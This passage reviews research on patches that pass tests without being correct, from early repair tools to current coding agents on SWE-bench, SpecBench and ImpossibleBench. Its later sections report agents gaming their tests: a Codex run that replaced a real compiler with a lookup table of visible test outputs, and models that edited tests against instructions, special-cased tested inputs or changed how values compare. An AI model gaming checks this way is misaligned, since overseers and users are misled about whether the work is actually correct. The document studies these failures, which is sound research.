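Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the test harness, added the tests they had written against the wrong patches, and repeated every run that had produced a wrong patch, with the same random seed. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it found none. One likely reason is that its search space rarely contained a correct patch. SPR, a later tool, had correct patches in its search space for 20 of the 105 benchmark entries, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's space. The stronger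 tests made GenProg look worse, but they screened its patches better, since it now produced no patch instead of a wrong one.

People judged correctness by reading the code, and two of the four researchers, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, were developing a competing tool, SPR. But Qi and colleagues published a failing test for each patch they rejected, and their verdicts agreed with the developers' own fixes. They also found that 36 of the 105 supposed bugs were deliberate changes to what a program did. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) reported similar results for Java versions of GenProg and Kali, along with Nopol, on another benchmark of 224 bugs from Java projects. Manual analysis of 42 plausible patches found only 8 that were undoubtedly correct.

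### Two test suites for every program

A test written after reading a patch can prove that patch wrong, but it does not measure how well patches generalise. Measuring that requires a second set of tests that exists before the repair starts. Smith and colleagues, including Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's developers, built a benchmark with such tests.

The 998 buggy programs were student submissions from an introductory C course. The six assignments were small, such as finding the smallest of four numbers or counting syllables, and the instructor's solutions ran from 13 to 24 lines. Each assignment had two test suites of 6 to 10 tests each. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, choosing an input from each class of inputs that the program should treat alike. The other came mostly from KLEE, a tool that analyses a program to generate tests, and it exercised every branch of the instructor's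 solution.

In the main experiment, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair) tried to repair the 778 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. The tools worked with a quarter, half, three quarters or all of those tests. Each tool made 20 attempts per program with each share of the tests, using different random seeds, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg found a plausible patch for 60% of the programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57%. The median patch from either tool passed 75% of KLEE's tests, which were held out during repair, and the averages were 69% for GenProg and 72% for TrpAutoRepair. These pass rates do not show what share of the patches were wrong.

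Patches built with more of the instructor's tests passed more of the held-out tests. The trend was statistically clear for both tools, but it explained little of the variation between patches. The patches generalised much worse when Smith and colleagues swapped the suites, giving the tools KLEE's tests and holding out the instructor's. KLEE's suite covered every branch of a correct solution, but it was not good at rejecting wrong patches.

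With TrpAutoRepair, the more tests a program passed before the repair, the more likely the patch was to lower its held-out score, and programs that passed most tests often ended up worse than before. Most self-modifying agents are in the same position, since they start from a version that already does many tasks. By contrast, GenProg's patches broke more held-out tests than they fixed when the program had passed fewer than 75% of the repair tests, and broke about as many as they fixed above that.

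The students overfitted too, and their final versions failed some of KLEE's tests. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' held-out scores and the tools', although the students' scores varied more. The students had the full written requirements, but their grade depended on how many of the instructor's tests they passed. They could submit as often as they liked to a grading program, which told them only how many of those tests had passed. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the grading incentive from ordinary mistakes by beginners.

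Two remedies had almost no effect. GenProg normally trims its patches to the smallest change that still passes, on the theory that small changes are less likely to contain special cases. Turning this step off made no detectable difference. Smith and colleagues also combined three or more patches for the same bug and chose each output by vote. This did no better than using single patches, except for a negligible gain when TrpAutoRepair used KLEE's tests. Patches made from the same tests were apparently too similar for their errors to cancel out.

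### Counting the patches that a search could find

GenProg's reruns produced no patches, which suggests that the choice of candidate patches matters as much as the tests. Long and Rinard (2016) measured how many correct and plausible patches were in the search spaces of their own tools, SPR and Prophet, in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*.

Both tools start from a ranked list of suspicious statements and apply the same kinds of change. They can loosen or tighten an if condition, make a statement conditional, insert a conditional return or break, initialise memory, replace a value, or copy a statement from elsewhere and alter it. For changes that involve a condition, they use the staged method introduced in *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis*. The tool first leaves the condition blank and checks whether any sequence of true and false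 values would make the tests pass. If none would, it drops the change. Otherwise, it looks for an actual condition that produces those values.

SPR and Prophet try their candidate patches in different orders. SPR follows rules that its developers wrote by hand, while Prophet uses a statistical model, trained on past fixes by human programmers, to estimate how likely a patch is to be correct given the surrounding code.

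Long and Rinard set up 16 search spaces for each of the 69 real bugs in GenProg's benchmark. The spaces varied in how many suspicious statements the tools considered, from 100 to 2,000, and in whether the tools could build more complex conditions and replacement values. For 45 bugs, none of the spaces contained a correct patch. Long and Rinard ran both tools on the other 24 bugs for up to 12 hours per search and examined every plausible patch the tools found.

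Correct patches were rare. In its standard search space, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for bugs in programs other than PHP, and 7 of them were correct. It found 285 for PHP, of which 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's 8,471 tests, since no other program in the benchmark had more than 773. The number of tests probably explains much of the difference, but the programs and their bugs also differ in other ways.

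A plausible patch picked at random would have been correct about once in 370 times outside PHP. But Prophet's first plausible patch was correct for 5 of the 6 bugs outside PHP that had a correct patch in the standard space. Prophet ordered the patches using a model of human fixes, not the tests, and this model contained information about correctness that the test suites lacked.

The next table shows the results when Long and Rinard enlarged the search space. It covers all the programs, including PHP, but only the bugs that have a correct patch in that space.

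| Tool and search space | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch found first | Wrong patch found first | No plausible patch in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, standard | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Prophet, standard with more complex conditions | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Prophet, largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| SPR, standard | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| SPR, largest | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The largest space had correct patches for five more bugs, but Prophet repaired nine fewer, for two reasons. Some searches ran out of time before reaching a plausible patch, because the average number of candidate templates per bug grew more than tenfold. In others, Prophet found a wrong patch that passed the tests before it reached the correct one. The second row isolates this second effect, because allowing more complex conditions added no repairable bugs and caused no extra timeouts. Outside PHP, it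 raised the number of plausible patches from 2,564 to 10,968. Prophet lost four correct repairs as a result.

These experiments show the selection problem from the earlier calculations in real programs. An agent that can write arbitrary code has a far larger search space than either tool. Whether that helps or hurts depends on the order in which it proposes changes, because with a fixed test suite, each added kind of edit also adds new ways for incorrect code to pass.

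### Repair by symbolic constraints

Some tools derive a patch from the tests instead of guessing patches and trying them. This might reduce overfitting, because the tool works out what the code has to do before writing it. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, tested this on Angelix, its predecessor SemFix, and two versions of Angelix that used different engines to write the new code, CVC4 and Enumerative.

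Angelix picks a suspicious expression and replaces it with an unknown value. It runs the tests symbolically, carrying the unknown through the program as a formula, and calculates which values would give the expected outputs. Then it builds an expression that produces those values. It starts with two tests, checks the result on the whole suite, and adds any failing test to the constraints.

The constraints are only as complete as the tests. Le and colleagues give the example of an expression that must equal 1 when *x* is 1 and *y* is 2. Both *y* − *x* and *x* satisfy this. Angelix selects the candidate closest in form to the original code, so if the faulty expression was *x* − *y*, it would probably select *y* − *x*. This rule is sensible, but it rests on a guess about what programmers usually get wrong.

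Le and colleagues used two benchmarks, each with a separate held-out test suite. One was a subset of the student programs from Smith and colleagues. The other was Codeflaws, a set of programming contest entries with one suite that contestants could use and another that the organisers kept back. A patch counted as overfitting if it failed any held-out test. On the student programs, 61 of Angelix's 81 patches overfitted (75%), and the rates for the other three tools were between 80% and 87%. On Codeflaws, the rate was 54% for Angelix and between 68% and 87% for the others.

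Le and colleagues concluded that giving these tools more tests did not substantially reduce overfitting. Their counts for the student programs support this. Angelix's overfitting rate was 84% with a quarter of the tests, 79% with three quarters and 75% with all of them. For Codeflaws, the corresponding rates were 88%, 79% and 54%, a much larger fall than their conclusion suggests. The size of the fall is uncertain because the figures for partial suites pool five random samples, while the full-suite figure comes from a separate run.

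The origin of the tests also mattered less for Angelix than for GenProg. When KLEE's tests guided the repair, 73% of Angelix's patches overfitted, about the same as with the instructor's tests, but the rate for the CVC4 and Enumerative versions rose to about 95%. These two versions ignore the form of the original expression, which may explain why they overfit more than the standard Angelix. As with Prophet, a preference that did not come from the tests, in this case for the original expression's form, seems to have improved the patches.

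### Ten tools on forty small algorithms

By the late 2010s, researchers had tuned and tested many repair tools on the same few benchmarks. *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (2019), which covers 11 tools and 2,141 bugs, introduces the term "benchmark overfitting" for tools that do better on a familiar benchmark than on others. For *A comprehensive study of automatic program repair on the QuixBugs benchmark*, Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2021) chose QuixBugs, which repair researchers had seldom used. It has 40 classic algorithms, such as quicksort, each with a one-line bug. The bugs came from a contest in which programmers had one minute to fix each.

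Ten tools produced 338 plausible patches, and Ye and colleagues judged by hand that 180 of them (53.3%) were overfitting. According to an earlier version of the study, one researcher compared each patch with a correct reference program and discussed the verdict with another. They labelled a patch incorrect only if they could produce an input on which the patched program and the reference gave different outputs.

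The 53.3% is a share of patches, and those patches covered only 16 programs, an average of about 21 each. No tool produced a plausible patch for the other 24 programs. A few programs with many wrong patches could change the percentage considerably, so it is a poor guide to how often a user with a new bug would get a wrong patch.

### What a second suite can detect

A patch that fails a held-out test has not generalised from one suite to the other, and it is wrong if the test's expected output is right. Expected outputs usually are right, but Ye and colleagues had to correct the test data for three QuixBugs programs before they could use it. A patch that passes every held-out test may still be wrong, so in their earlier study Ye and colleagues labelled patches that passed all the automatically generated tests "unknown", not "correct". The overfitting rates that Le and colleagues measured are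 therefore minimums, provided that the expected outputs were right.

In the median assignment, two careful test suites together cover only nine of the thirteen possible orderings of three numbers. The instructor's seven tests cover the six orderings without ties and the one where all three numbers are equal, and KLEE's six tests add two more. No test has the second and third numbers equal and the first one different, so a patch that went wrong only in that case would pass both suites, even though the function is about twenty lines long and the input is quite ordinary.

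Smith and colleagues chose small programs because they needed many programs that they could test thoroughly in two independent ways. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to large programs. Studies by Qi and colleagues and by Long and Rinard used large programs and also found overfitting, but the researchers had to judge patches by reading them and comparing them with the developers' fixes. The agreement between the two kinds of study is good evidence that overfitting is not limited to student code, but it does not establish how often overfitting occurs in large programs in general.

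The experiments also tested only tools that can make a few kinds of edit and don't read bug reports or descriptions of what the program is for. A coding agent built on a language model can read both and write new code, so its rate of wrong patches could be much lower or higher than the rate for these tools.

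## Second examinations of coding-agent patches that passed

To find out whether coding agents write correct patches more often than the early repair tools did, researchers have applied a second standard to patches that passed a benchmark's tests.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Most of these studies use SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 issues from 12 open-source Python projects, or SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that OpenAI selected after 93 developers had screened out tasks with unfair tests. The agent receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and returns a patch. The grader applies the patch, adds the tests that the project's developers wrote or changed for their own fix, and runs the test files that contain them. At least one test that used to fail must now pass, and tests in those files that used to pass must still pass.

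The agent does not see these held-out tests while it works. Unlike GenProg's patches, its patches do not come from a long search against the tests, so the selection problem is much weaker. The problem returns when a self-modifying agent keeps the edits to itself that raise its SWE-bench score, so such an agent's patches may be wrong more often than those in the studies below.

### Comparison with the developers' fix

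In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from three tools: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

The grader runs only the test files that the developers changed, so Wang and colleagues first ran every test file in each repository. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the developers' fix passed, excluding unstable tests and tests of coding conventions such as trailing whitespace. By this standard, 68 patches (7.8%) were wrong. One patch changed the code that the web framework Django uses to encode session data in an older format. It failed a test of the corresponding decoder in another file, apparently because the encoder and decoder were no longer compatible. A benchmark can fix this weakness by running more of its existing tests.

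PatchDiff is a tool for finding errors that the developers' tests miss. It picks functions through which existing tests reach the changed code, then asks the language model GPT-4o mini to write tests that pass with one of two patches and fail with the other. It runs each of these tests 20 times on both versions to filter out random failures. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed all the developers' tests.

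One of CodeStory's patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation off crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates, although the point had none. SymPy checked each coordinate by calling a function that returns its imaginary part, and raised the error if Python treated the result as true. With evaluation off, Python treats every result as true. The developers changed the check to raise the error only if the imaginary part is known not to be zero. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off.

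Both versions accept (1, 2), and both passed the grader. PatchDiff's test turned evaluation off and tried to create a point with the imaginary number *i* as a coordinate. The developers' version correctly raised the error, but CodeStory's version created the invalid point. GenProg made the same kind of mistake when it removed the overflow check from libtiff, but CodeStory had a description of the problem to work from.

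A difference in behaviour is not always a mistake, so Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 (28.6%) certainly incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 incorrect patches solved the reported problem but broke something that had worked before, as in the SymPy case, and six solved it for only some inputs. Eleven of the 22 had passed all the developers' tests.

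In most of the undecided cases, the issue did not specify what should happen. For example, the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to disk because they contained a reference to a drawing canvas that Python cannot store. The only request in the issue was for saving to work. An agent's patch dropped the reference, so the reloaded figure had no canvas. With the developers' fix, the canvas was still available after reloading.

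The paper gives two figures for how much wrong patches inflate the tools' scores, 6.2 percentage points in the abstract and 6.4 in the body. If the sample is representative, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong, and the developers' tests caught another 23 that PatchDiff had missed. The total is about 97 wrong patches, or 11% of the 877 that passed. The tools passed 58.5% of the tasks on average, and 11% of that is 6.4 points, which matches the figure in the body. This is a low estimate because it counts all the undecided patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the share of passing patches that are wrong would be about 31%.

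Newer models pass many more of these tasks, but their patches still often differ from the developers'. In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passed 85.0% of the same 500 tasks. A language model then tried to write tests that each passing patch would fail and the developers' fix would pass. After these tests, only 58.2% of the tasks still had a passing patch. *SWE-Proof* reports the 26.8-point drop as a share of the passing patches, but it is a share of all 500 tasks. The correct share of the passing patches is 31.5%.

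That is close to PatchDiff's 29.6%, but patches may still have improved, because the later search for differences may have been much more thorough than one by GPT-4o mini. Ma and colleagues also treat every difference as evidence of an error, without the kind of manual check that left most of PatchDiff's sample undecided.

### Review by project maintainers

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on a trial that used human reviewers instead of tests. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. The SWE-bench grader had passed 265 of them and failed 31. The 31 were included to check whether the grader rejects good work, which it had done on only one of the 27 issues they covered.

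Without knowing whether a person or an agent had written each change, the maintainers said whether they would merge it or ask for revisions. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Any rejection of an agent's patch could therefore reflect a reviewer's taste or a change in a project's standards. METR corrects for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

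After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the agents' patches averaged 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate across the five models. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. Both gaps are measured over all attempts, including those that failed the grader. METR estimates that, even after the correction, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed.

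The maintainers could reject a passing patch because it did not solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for example verbose or against the project's conventions. A patch rejected only for poor code may still give the right answer on every input, so the half that were rejected were not necessarily all incorrect. METR gives the frequency of each reason only in a chart. The Decoder's news report *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* attributes many of the rejections to basic functional errors. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many attempts moved from failing the grader to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

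The agents had one attempt each and could not revise their work in response to comments, which human contributors normally do. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they usually have, though they knew the patches had passed tests. The newest model in the trial was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so the rejection rate for the agents of late 2026 could be quite different.

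### When the tests are at fault

A patch can also fail because the test is wrong, and OpenAI has audited two benchmarks for this. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the first audit, of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI selected 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because models had given inconsistent results on them over repeated runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found that some tests accepted only one implementation and others checked requirements that the issue never mentioned. Because OpenAI chose tasks on which models had trouble, the audit does not show how common these faults are among all 500.

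OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger tasks, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and this review found 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, also reviewed the flagged tasks and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

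That 30% combines faults with opposite effects. Overly strict tests reject valid work because they require details that the prompt does not give, such as a particular function name. Low-coverage tests accept incomplete work because they check too little of the requested feature. Only the low-coverage tests cast doubt on patches that passed, and they were a minority, the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents' review and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Most of the other faults make scores too low.

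The audit may well have missed some low-coverage tests, because its filter used traces of failed attempts, and tests that accept almost anything produce few failures.

The models' scores also show that some "broken" tasks can be passed. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, in eight months. If 200 tasks are broken, a model with that score passed at least 56 of them. Only about 30 of the 200 had low coverage as their main fault, so weak tests cannot explain all of those passes. In the other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated detail from the conventions of the surrounding code or remembered it from a public repository.

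The software that runs the tests can be wrong too. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, checked for such errors without running anything. Language models often reproduce a developer's fix exactly, and such a copy should pass. An archive of patches for Java bugs recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's exact copies as failures, but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's on the same bugs. Such different error rates could reverse a comparison between the two models.

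### Comparing the rates

| Study | Counted out of | Second standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 passing patches | All the developers' tests | 7.8% failed |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 passing patches | Generated tests and the developers' fix | 29.6% behaved differently |
| Wang and colleagues | 77 patches that behaved differently | Inspection by the researchers | 28.6% incorrect, 66.2% undecided |
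| Ma and colleagues | 425 passing patches | Generated tests and the developers' fix | 31.5% behaved differently |
| METR | 265 passing patches | Maintainers' decisions, corrected for the human baseline | About half not mergeable |
| OpenAI | 731 tasks | Review of the prompts and tests | 27.4% or 34.1% broken |

These figures measure different things, so their average would be meaningless, and it is a coincidence that several are near 30%. The 28.6% applies only to patches already under suspicion; the researchers' estimate for all passing patches is 11%. OpenAI's figures count tasks rather than patches, and most of the faults behind them make a benchmark too harsh. METR's figure includes bad style. Wu and colleagues, who audited 39 sources on patch correctness, refuse to pool rates for the same reason. For PatchDiff, they report only the direct counts, without the extrapolation to all 877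 patches.

Of these results, the 11% from Wang and colleagues is the closest to a measure of how often passing patches overfit. It applies to three tools from around the start of 2025 and is based on a sample of 77. The rate could be nearly three times as high if the undecided patches are wrong.

Undecided patches can also change which tool looks better. Nafis calls a comparison "decided" only if the same tool wins however the unknown cases turn out. LearnByInteract passed 60.2% of the tasks and OpenHands 53.0%. If all of LearnByInteract's suspicious patches were wrong, and OpenHands' were wrong only where they failed the developers' tests, OpenHands would lead by 49.2% to 39.4%. Under the opposite assumption, LearnByInteract would lead by far more than it does now. The manual inspection narrows this range, but it covered only 77 patches across all three tools.

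More testing cannot always settle which of two tools is better, because a test can show that a patch is wrong but not that it is right. Nafis proves that if two tools would tie were every patch of unknown correctness wrong, no number of further tests can decide between them. Someone has to show that at least one of those patches is correct, for example by reviewing it.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

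An agent working on an issue can run only the repository's existing tests and any tests it writes itself. A self-modifying agent that writes tests for its own changes is in a similar position.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how much such tests have to do with the bug. They ran the model gpt-5.6-sol on 110 tasks, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from a newer collection, for a total of 643 runs. Whenever the agent ran a check after its first edit to the code, they recorded the check and later ran it again on the original buggy code and on the developers' fix. For 2,548 checks that had passed on the agent's code, both of these runs gave a usable result:

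| On the buggy code | On the developers' fix | Checks | What a pass on the agent's code shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1,007 | The patch changes the faulty behaviour as the developers' fix does |
| Fails | Fails | 370 | The patch changes something, but not as the developers did |
| Passes | Passes | 1,141 | The patch has not broken this behaviour |
| Passes | Fails | 30 | The patch keeps behaviour that the developers' fix changes |

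The checks in the last two rows, 46.0% of the total, would have passed even if the agent had done nothing. Many of them are still useful, because a patch should not break what already works, but they are no evidence that the bug is gone. In 23.8% of the ordinary runs, the agent submitted its patch with only this kind of passing check. The 370 checks in the second row depend on details of the agent's own patch, and the developers' fix would fail them if they were used as acceptance tests.

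Xu and Wu then tried telling the agent, after each passing check, whether the check also passed on the buggy code. The share of runs that ended without any bug-specific evidence fell to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% for agents that got only a general reminder to think about their evidence. But the patches passed the benchmark's own tests at about the same rate, 66.8% and 66.0%. Either the agents were already writing good patches in many of the runs where they had poor evidence, or the benchmark's tests are too coarse to detect the improvement. The share of runs without bug-specific evidence also varied widely by model and harness. On a subset of 20 tasks, it was 18.9% for gpt-5.6-sol, 40.5% for its sibling gpt-5.6-terra, and 8.3% for gpt-5.6-sol when it had to plan first and verify at the end.

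Models also have trouble when asked directly for a test that exposes a bug. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the faulty functions and failing tests for 832 Java bugs and asked each for a patch and additional tests. The share of these additional tests that failed on the buggy program and passed on the developers' fix was only 30.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48.4% for GPT-5. The models had one attempt and could not run anything, so an agent that can execute its tests should do better. But a wrong patch could still pass those tests because, as Cai and colleagues point out, a model can misunderstand the bug in the same way in both its patch and its test.

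Human approval does not guarantee that a test exercises the problem either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that coding agents had written and maintainers had merged. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code. This is partly to be expected, since slow code can give the right answer, and it is useful to test that a fix has not changed that answer. But such tests cannot show that the code got faster. A maintainer's decision to merge is an imperfect oracle too, since 9 of 30 merged fixes brought no significant gain on the main workload or made it slower.

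In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured what happens when agents running late-2026 models rely on their own tests and then build on the result. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request starts in a new conversation, with the code from the previous request. The agent submits its work when it believes the request is done. Hidden tests then check the work, but the agent never learns the result.

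The ten models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed between 66% and 84% of the requests. After all 20 requests, the code passed every hidden test in 51% of attempts on average, from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Some failures may be unfair to the agents, because a model wrote the requests from the hidden tests and could have left out a requirement. To reduce this risk, models from three families compared each request with its tests, and all had to accept it.

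As in self-modification, each change in a chain builds on earlier ones, but here the agents were changing other people's software. When all the earlier work had passed the hidden tests, the agents did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers'. But a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code, and 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request on the developers' code. Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed passed again after later changes.

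The agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake, and models that reviewed finished code were right about whether it was correct only 53% of the time. Outside feedback helped more. When Cuadron and Gupta sent the agents a short message after each failed request saying that verification had failed, and allowed one repair, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. But the repairs also raised the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

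## Experiments on coding agents that optimise against visible tests

Unlike an agent working on SWE-bench, a self-modifying agent sees at least a score after each attempt, and it can often also read the tests. Several experiments give coding agents this kind of access and measure the effect on their code.

### Testing features one at a time

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 large programming tasks. They range from a JSON parser, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel, whose reference solution has 110,000. The agent gets a written specification, a skeleton program and a visible test suite, and it can run the tests and revise its program many times.

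Each visible test exercises one feature, while the held-out tests combine features. For a SQL database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test may need all three in a single query. The specification states that users will combine features in this way, and the reference solution passes both suites. The measure is the difference between the two scores:

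Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

Almost all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. For tasks under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size (28 in the paper's abstract), but size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

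Some of this growth may come from the long tasks having fewer tests per line of code. Short and long tasks both average roughly 50 visible tests, or about ten per thousand lines of code for the short tasks and about one for the long ones. The experiment does not show whether large programs would still have larger gaps if the number of visible tests grew in proportion to program length.

A programmer who honestly tried to follow the specification could also have a positive Δ, which Zhao and colleagues call the "reward hacking gap", because the held-out tests are harder. Suppose each feature works 97% of the time a program uses it, and failures are independent. A test of one feature then passes 97% of the time, but a test that combines five passes only 86% of the time, so Δ is 11 points without any gaming.

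Weaker models matched the stronger ones on the visible tests but fell behind on the combinations, so their gaps were larger. Inability explains this at least as well as gaming, since a programmer who can build parts but not a coherent system would produce the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. A more common fault was "feature isolation", where an agent writes separate code for each feature with no shared representation of the data. One SQL database built this way passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. By the definitions used here, most such programs are honest but incomplete.

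Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combinations to the visible suite, which gave agents a direct incentive to get them right. The gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work when the visible tests covered it. On several other tasks the gap hardly changed, and for a C compiler it rose by 25 points, so lack of incentive cannot be the main problem in those cases. Δ is still useful for measuring how far a visible score overstates the quality of a program, whatever the cause, but it has to be read alongside the held-out score, because some C compilers that did not work at all had a gap of 0.

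A gap can also appear when a person supervises the work. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler, using a public collection of more than 900 C programs as tests. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the failures were invalid programs the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The public collection checks only that valid programs run correctly. Half of SpecBench's 299 held-out tests for this task came from that same collection, so they were not held out from this compiler. Without them, its held-out score would be about 66%.

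### More attempts against the same tests

The clearest case of gaming in SpecBench arose while a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, was writing a C compiler. The agent was run by AIDE, a search program that keeps a tree of versions and prompts the agent to extend the most promising ones. Early in the run, the agent wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. For another version, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This version only looked up its input in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and AIDE selected it as the better program.

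This case meets even the strict definition of Skalse and colleagues, because the switch raised the proxy score and lowered the true one. The agent had already produced a better program, but the selection rule discarded it. An acceptance gate that keeps the version with the higher visible score would make the same choice.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, which stayed above zero throughout the typical run and often grew in the worst runs. Zhao and colleagues compared AIDE with two simpler methods, one that refines a single program step by step and another that does the same but keeps the best version so far. No method was best for every agent. AIDE gave the highest held-out score with Codex, but it had the largest gap with the open-source agent OpenCode. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points under all three methods.

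An earlier version of the work, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, measured how longer searches affect code that has to be fast or efficient. In 43 tasks, agents sped up GPU kernels, small programs that each perform a single operation on a graphics chip. The visible score was the kernel's speed alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. Another ten tasks were optimisation problems such as scheduling and packing, where agents saw results on only some of the test cases. The researchers counted a run as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. This happened in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the others. The share of kernel tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 points after 100.

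Here too, some of the work given this label is legitimate. If a kernel takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 0.5% faster, and ordinary variation in timing can hide that. The agent has raised the visible score, but the score was a poor guide to what the user wanted. The increase over 100 steps is still a warning for anyone planning a long search, because most of the later visible gains came without a matching hidden gain.

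The researchers work for Weco AI, which sells agents of this kind, and three of the four helped develop AIDE. They therefore have a stake in the subject, although several of their results reflect poorly on their own search method.

Repeated attempts can raise the share of wrong programs among those accepted, even if the agent learns nothing between attempts. Suppose an agent has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. On an easy task, each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. On a hard task, these chances are 1% and 4%. The agent stops working on a task once an attempt passes.

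| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a passing program | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 99.7 | 58 | 41.7 |

The extra attempts more than double the number of correct programs, but they raise the number of wrong ones fourteenfold. On any one task, the chance that a passing program is correct does not depend on the number of attempts. The overall share of correct programs falls because the extra attempts mostly go to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

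### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures gaming separately from inability by changing the tests so that no program can both follow the written task and pass. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to reject 7. In the "one-off" version, a language model changed the expected result of one test. In the "conflicting" version, the model added a copy of an existing test with a different expected result, so that the same input needed two different answers.

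The instructions give the written task priority over the tests. They tell the agent not to edit the tests, and to stop and report any test that contradicts the task. Correct and incorrect programs both fail under these conditions, so a model's lack of skill cannot raise its score, although it does raise Δ. Lack of skill can lower the score, because some exploits take skill.

Zhong and colleagues made 349 impossible tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. For SWE-bench, they ran the altered tests on the developers' fix and on the unchanged code, and dropped any task where either passed. They could not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because they had no reference solutions for them.

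On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and OpenAI's o3 39%. An agent that followed its instructions would have scored 0%. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and o3 all passed about half. The rates on the puzzles were much lower. GPT-5 passed three of the 103 puzzles in the one-off version (2.9%).

More than 79% of the passes by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting tasks came from editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases for the tested inputs, changed how values compare with each other, or made a function's answer depend on earlier calls. Read-only test files would stop the edits but not these other methods.

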